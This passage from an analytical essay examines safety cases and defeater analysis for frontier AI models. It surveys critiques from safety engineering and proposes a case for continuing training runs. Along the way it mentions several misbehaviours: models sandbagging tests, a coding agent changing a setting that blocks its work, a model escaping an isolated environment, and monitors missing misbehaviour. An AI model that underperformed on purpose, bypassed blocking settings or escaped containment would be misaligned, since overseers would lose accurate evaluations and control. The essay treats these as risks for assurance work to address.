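The status can be open, mitigated or residual. The full card also has fields for the assumptions behind the doubt, the reliability of the proposed remedy and any disagreement between reviewers. Gohar and colleagues found that filling in the cards forced people to be specific. Several defeaters in the published literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", which is too vague to investigate.

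Gohar and colleagues tried the form on a drone's collision-avoidance system and a circuit made of DNA, and published twelve more cards for other systems. None of the worked examples is an AI model's evaluation, and studies of how other people use the cards are still to come. The drone card attaches its doubt to claim C3.2, but the accompanying text attaches it to G1.2. They expect software to fill in most of the identifying details, which should reduce such mismatches.

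A neat set of cards can also mislead, because a developer may omit or misclassify doubts, or include only convenient ones, to make a case look stronger. Gohar and colleagues call this "defeater hacking" and suggest formal criteria for completeness, automated searches of logs and past failures, and outside assessment as possible remedies.

For frontier models, the most useful entry may be the condition for reopening a doubt. The team in the invented example eliminated its doubt about the token budget by doubling the budget with one scaffold. If a new scaffold lets the model use a much longer run, that evidence no longer applies, and the card should go back to "open" even though the model hasn't changed.

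## Can the method work for open-ended, general-purpose models?

A defeater card can record only a doubt that somebody has thought of, so analysts may eliminate every doubt on the list and still miss one that matters.

The engineer in the keypad example had the same doubt but could do a lot to reduce it. A keypad has a fixed set of keys and one purpose, so the engineer could go through the keys, the users and the conditions of use and ask what could go wrong with each.

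A general-purpose model has no such starting point. Suppose a developer sorts the model's possible uses by ten kinds of user, fifteen subjects and twenty tools that users can connect in any combination. That makes 10 × 15 × 2²⁰, or about 157 million settings, without counting prompts or other models. Most of these settings raise no new doubt, but the developer has no reliable way to tell which ones do.

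Nuclear plants and aircraft also face endless combinations of events, so the sheer number is only part of the difficulty. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain that engineers pick the worst credible event of each kind, such as the largest credible tsunami, and design for that. A plant that can withstand it can also withstand smaller ones, so one analysis removes doubts about countless milder cases. Bloomfield and Rushby think it may be difficult to list a set of such events with adequate coverage for AI.

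The cyber template uses a similar argument, that a model too weak to help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This works only if tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for every model. Claude Haiku 5.5's uneven results in biology show that a developer can't assume this.

An incomplete list of doubts weakens some parts of an inability argument more than others. The evaluators built the test server and the scoring program themselves, so a good checklist can cover most of the ways these fail. A particular attacker's budget and skill put some limit on the doubts about elicitation. But nothing comparable limits the doubts about what a model could do in the world, or about which threats the developer has missed.

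### What safety engineers find missing

Bloomfield and Rushby come to AI from outside the field, after decades of work on systems such as flight controls. They describe traditional safety engineering in eight steps. The table combines the specification and verification steps and compares an autopilot with a general-purpose model.

| Step | Autopilot | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the environment | The aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how they fail | Unknown, because customers choose the use |
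| State what the system must do | For example, hold altitude within a set range | Whatever a user asks for |
| Find the hazards | For example, the nose pitches down without a command | Different for each application |
| Set safety requirements | For example, no single fault may cause a catastrophe | Impossible to finish without the hazards |
| Check that the requirements cover the hazards | Engineers repeat the process until it stabilises | Impossible to finish without the hazards |
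| Specify, build and verify the system | Mainly code review, static analysis and testing | Nobody knows in detail how a trained model works |
| Make the overall safety case | Justifies the results of every other step | Has all the gaps above |

Verification is hard for anything built with machine learning. The first five steps are hard for general-purpose models in particular, because developers intend these models as components for many different applications. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the application developers have to carry out those steps.

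Finding hazards is difficult even when a machine has one purpose. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification; investigators have traced them all to safety requirements that didn't deal with the hazards. Their example is the software behind the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, where nobody had dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. Aircraft makers know what an aircraft is for and have a century of accidents to learn from, and they still miss hazards. An AI developer should therefore expect even a careful list of hazards to have gaps.

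In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) object to the shift in attention from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" and want it reversed. The US aviation regulator, for instance, certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. On this view, a claim that a model is safe has no clear meaning until somebody specifies where the model will be used.

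In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) also favour external guards and several layers of defence over trust in the AI component itself. A guard is a simpler device that checks what the main system does and steps in when necessary. For example, operators can monitor a nuclear reactor with a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow, without modelling everything in the core. With a guard, engineers don't need a complete list of the ways the main system can fail, as long as every dangerous failure affects something the guard measures.

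Guards are a good alternative where checking an action is much simpler than choosing it. That condition is easier to meet for a robot arm than for a chatbot. A clutch that slips under too much load limits the arm's force whatever the software does, but no single measurement separates a dangerous chemistry answer from a harmless one. A chatbot's guard is usually another AI model, which needs a safety argument too. Many uses of AI in machinery meet the condition, but fewer of the uses that worry frontier developers do.

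Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, raise a different objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They argue that safety cases for frontier AI mostly begin too late, when the model already exists and a release decision is due. An aero engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and bird-strike testing is one check among many. They write that a frontier model is presented as safe "because the developer cannot find issues with the system upon deployment".

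Feakins and colleagues also think it is unclear which hazards a developer should identify. Many frontier safety cases count only catastrophes, with thresholds such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when its foreseeable damage reaches such a threshold, and who decides. The answer affects the list of defeaters, because a doubt is relevant only if the problem it raises could lead to a harm the top claim covers.

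The example from Feakins and colleagues shows how easily gaps arise. Its top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and the supporting argument covers two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. They offer these as illustrations, but a developer who filled in the diagram as drawn would be arguing that the system does not lead to catastrophe without addressing cyberattacks.

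### The case for going ahead anyway

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, defend the use of safety cases for these models. They accept that a safety case must state where its argument applies, but say this context can be a public release in which many people use the model in open-ended ways, rather than one specific use. They also assume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

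This answers the objection that a general-purpose model has no context, but it doesn't produce a list of what could go wrong in that context. Buhl and colleagues would ask the developer for a report on how it identified risks, with outside verification. That is the right kind of evidence, since only facts about the search for risks can support a claim that the search was thorough. The report can reduce doubt about whether the list is complete, but I don't see how it could eliminate that doubt for a public release, so somebody would still have to accept what remains as a residual risk.

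Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the target. As an illustration only, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Suppose a developer is 99% confident that its model lacks the ability to cause such an event. To meet the target, the chance of the event in a year would have to be below 1 in 100,000 if the model does have the ability. The developer would need more than the inability claim to show this, and few of the claims examined so far leave as little as 1% doubt.

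The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety cases for AI, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are at an early stage and that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more capable systems. Buhl and colleagues also cite critics who think safety cases give false assurance, and they acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

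The AI safety researcher Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues cite, raises a more basic objection. He thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Eliminative argumentation partly meets this objection, because developers can use each defeater to decide what evidence to collect. But a company can still fill in a list of defeaters mechanically.

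### Problems that a complete list would not solve

Even if the list of doubts were complete, some of them, such as sandbagging, would apply to every test. If a developer splits one broad claim into twenty narrow ones, the same doubt remains open for each, and putting an expiry date on the claims doesn't resolve it.

Developers are also trying to build many of the abilities they claim their models lack. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* calls this a fundamental concern, because situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful. For example, a coding agent saves its user time when it notices which setting is blocking its work and changes it. Most of Google DeepMind's awareness tests looked for much the same behaviour. An AI company's product team may therefore be working towards an ability that its safety team needs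 the model to lack, whereas nobody designs a keypad so that its keys bounce. Doubts about such an ability, once eliminated, will probably come back with the next model.

The pace of releases is less of an obstacle than it looks. Developers now replace models within months, and one round of that review took three months, but the six reviewers worked part-time. Working full-time, the same team might have finished in about 13 days. Four person-months of work also costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

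Answering the reviewers takes longer than reviewing. A developer can reword a claim in an afternoon, but a new human trial in a laboratory can last eight weeks. The review does not establish how many rounds a case would need or whether reviewers could work faster. The time needed to gather new evidence will therefore probably limit the speed of the process, and adding reviewers won't shorten it.

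The people who write the case usually work for the company that wants to release the model. The review recommends that the organisation, not an individual, act as the author, and that it treat challenges as normal and blame nobody for faults. This could make it easier for an employee to raise a doubt about a colleague's work, but the company would still have an interest in concluding that the model can be released.

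### Narrower claims

A developer can restore some of the missing boundaries by making a narrower claim. Suppose a bank uses a model to answer customers' questions, and the model can look up a balance, block a card and transfer the customer to staff. An analyst can ask how each of these three actions could cause harm. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this kind of hazard analysis feasible for AI with a specific function.

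The narrower claim depends on people staying within the stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that users adapt to a system and use it in "off-label or imaginative ways". A customer might get the bank's assistant to write malicious code. This adds a doubt to the list, but the bank can manage it by restricting the model's inputs and outputs, then hiring people to try to get round the restrictions.

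Many narrow claims together don't establish a broad one. Sound arguments about a hundred products don't cover the next product, or someone using two of them together. They can also miss harm that is small in each product but large overall. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale. A developer that sells open access to a model makes a broad claim, even if it doesn't write one down.

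As a compromise, they suggest studying representative applications in detail, using all eight steps, in addition to the worst cases that governments and companies tend to discuss. They note that nobody has explained how those worst cases were chosen. Detailed studies would be a good way to find kinds of doubt that recur across many uses. Still, a sample of applications can't bound the rest the way the largest credible tsunami bounds smaller ones.

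### Cases that deployers finish

If application developers have to find the hazards, the model's developer could give them part of the argument as a component case, like those that suppliers provide for the parts of a larger product. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes such cases as modules that fit together, so each company argues only about what it controls.

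Barrett and colleagues found that customers of frontier AI would benefit from component cases, but that frontier developers do not currently provide them. Google DeepMind's published case could not serve as a component case for the fictional robot maker in their example.

A list of open defeaters could be the most useful part of a component case. The developer would eliminate doubts that concern the model alone, such as whether the scorer is faulty, and pass on to customers those that depend on how the model is used. For example, the developer might state that it tested the model without web access and with a budget of 10 million tokens. A customer who plans to add web access would know that the test results don't cover their product, and could pay for a new test or leave web access out.

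This division of work suits accidents in products much better than misuse. A criminal who buys access to a model will not complete a safety case, and no single customer can detect an attacker who spreads a task over several services. For misuse through open access, only the developer can finish the argument, and it must do so for an unbounded range of uses.

### Expiry dates and monitoring

A claim with a time limit needs a shorter list of doubts, because the developer doesn't have to foresee everything that could change later. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for one year of expected improvements in scaffolds and prompts, and for further training that uses over 10% of the computing power of the original training. If changes exceed either allowance, the developer must prepare a new case.

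The allowance for training is easy to check if the weights stay on the developer's servers, because the developer knows how much computing it has used. Nobody keeps a similar record of progress in scaffolds. The developer would have to rerun a fixed set of tasks with the best new scaffolds every few weeks to see how much of the scaffold allowance had been used up.

A calendar expiry date is simpler but weaker, because something important can change before the date arrives. A larger token budget greatly raised AISI's estimate of the best models' cyber ability, and a customer could have made that change on the day of release. A sensible case would include both a date, so that nobody forgets to review it, and a list of events that would make it expire sooner.

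Google DeepMind's documents implicitly limit how long a test result holds. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will also stay below it. The outside review objects that the company is meanwhile working to improve some of the relevant abilities, and says the case should specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

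Monitoring can supply those observations. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed continuous, incremental assurance, partly because people saw traditional assurance as slow, costly and an obstacle to innovation. Feakins and colleagues likewise describe a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. Real use will reveal doubts no analyst imagined, so monitoring is the most direct remedy for an incomplete list.

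It works only if people can act on a new doubt in time:

*time to detect + time to respond < time until serious harm*

The cyber template allows seven days for this. That may be enough for a slow fraud, but Knight Capital's losses built up in only 45 minutes. For a biological weapon, the useful help might come in a few conversations, and the harm would follow months later where the developer can't see it.

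Withdrawing the model may not undo the damage either. Barrett and colleagues raise three timing problems for their robot maker: there is a delay between detection and response, the model's ability grows while the claim is still in force, and code is already inside robots that customers have bought. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish harms that society can recover from without unacceptable losses from those it can't reverse, such as the loss of secret information. Monitoring is a reasonable answer to an incomplete list of doubts when the likely harms are reversible, but otherwise the developer has to find the important doubts before release.

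### Evidence about how developers made the model

Feakins and colleagues want the argument to draw on decisions throughout a model's life, such as removing dangerous material from its training data. This could strengthen an inability claim in a way that more testing can't. If a model fails a biology test and its training records show that it never saw the relevant material, the developer has an explanation for the failure. Training records could also help developers check for sandbagging by showing whether any part of training rewarded low scores.

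The comparison with aircraft engines is limited, because a careful process is good evidence of safety only where experience shows that careful processes lead to safe products. Bloomfield and Rushby credit aviation's verification methods, which they call quite elementary, with an extensive record of success. Nobody has a similar record linking how a model is trained to what it turns out to be able to do.

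Feakins and colleagues' example illustrates the problem. They accept that developers cannot completely remove information relevant to weapons because the training data is so large. Their example therefore adds training from human feedback, and then a method that teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. These steps make the model less willing to help but don't show that it is unable to, so they belong in an argument about safeguards.

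### More people, and machines, looking for doubts

Outside challengers are the remedy with the best evidence, since the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case doubled the list of doubts. They are also the natural choice when authors have a stake in the result. But they can't prove that a list is complete, even if a second team adds little to it.

Challengers could keep pace with development better than they do now. According to the review of Google DeepMind's case, closer contact could have let the reviewers reject the case early and ask for the missing information before doing more work. A developer could go further and keep a team of challengers on a standing contract. They would already know the argument when a new model arrives and would have to examine only what changed. A team on a long contract may start to share the developer's assumptions, so some of its members should rotate out from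 time to time.

Language models could search for defeaters even faster. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test in which an OpenAI model answered 22 questions about the notation of eliminative argumentation. Some questions asked for a definition, and others asked the model to write a sample claim with a defeater. Two experts rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The average rating was 1.40 overall, 1.35 for questions that asked the model to generate something, and 1.78 for questions about meaning.

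This shows that the model had learned the notation, but not that it could find a real fault in an actual safety case, a question Shahandashti and colleagues left to a later phase of their work. The model is also long out of date, and current ones would presumably do much better.

A more informative experiment would give a current model a safety case whose faults human reviewers had already found but not published. Researchers could then count how many of those faults the model found, how many good new doubts it raised, and how many of its suggestions wasted the reviewers' time. The last count matters because a model can produce many plausible doubts quickly, and someone has to decide which ones are worth testing with an experiment.

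Using a model to challenge a case about itself or a closely related model raises the problem of shared blind spots again. Barrett and colleagues add that documents written by AI can look coherent when no person understands them. They suggest requiring decision-makers to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They devised tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone. Language models look most useful as a source of suggestions for people who already know the case, at least until someone has measured what the models miss.

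### A safety case for continuing a training run

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Most of the arguments considered so far concern the release of a finished model. Buhl and colleagues had already suggested that safety cases could inform development decisions, such as whether to begin a training run.

In one respect, this decision suits eliminative argumentation better than a public release does. During training, the developer decides which tools the model has, which networks it can reach and which employees can use it. A claim that four more weeks of training in this set-up will not cause serious harm therefore covers a limited environment and a fixed period. Analysts can examine the connections one at a time, much as the engineer examined the keypad.

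The model is harder to pin down, because it changes while the claim is in force. Evaluators can test a saved copy today, but the claim also covers the more capable model that will exist in four weeks. The developer needs a forecast of how fast abilities will grow, and the forecast has defeaters too. A case for continuing a run might include these:

| Doubt | Evidence that would reduce it | Finding that should pause the run |
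|---|---|---|
| The model could get out of its isolated environment | A separate team attacks the environment with the strongest model available | Any route out |
| A dangerous ability could appear between tests | Tests of saved copies at fixed amounts of computing | A score above the forecast range |
| The tests understate what the model can do | Fine-tuning a saved copy on demonstrations | A large gain from a few examples |
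| Monitors would miss misbehaviour | Staff plant known examples and count how many the monitors catch | A catch rate below the agreed level |
| The list leaves out an important doubt | Two teams search separately and compare their lists | Little overlap between the lists |

The last column is the main thing defeater analysis would add to a bare requirement for a safety case. A developer in the middle of an expensive run has a strong reason to explain away a bad result. If it has agreed in advance which findings would stop the run, it has less room to do so, and outsiders can check whether it kept to the agreement. The analysis would also record which doubts were still open when the run continued and who accepted them.

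Feakins and colleagues would probably object to a case that covers training alone. They criticise a separate "pretraining safety case" because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. The objection is reasonable, since a run can be safe while it lasts and still produce a model that nobody can safely release or keep secure. Carrying the open defeaters forward from the training case to the release case would address much of this problem. A doubt about elicitation that mattered little in an isolated environment could then be treated as serious when the developer wants to sell access.

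A requirement would also need someone with the power to reject a safety case. Buhl and colleagues expect developers and regulators to struggle to build enough capacity to review safety cases, and a review in the middle of a training run would have to be quick. Regulators could ease the time pressure by setting the review points before the run begins, so that challengers can prepare and the developer can plan for a pause. If the developer judges its own case, the five rows above would probably still improve its decisions, but the public would have little reason to trust those decisions.
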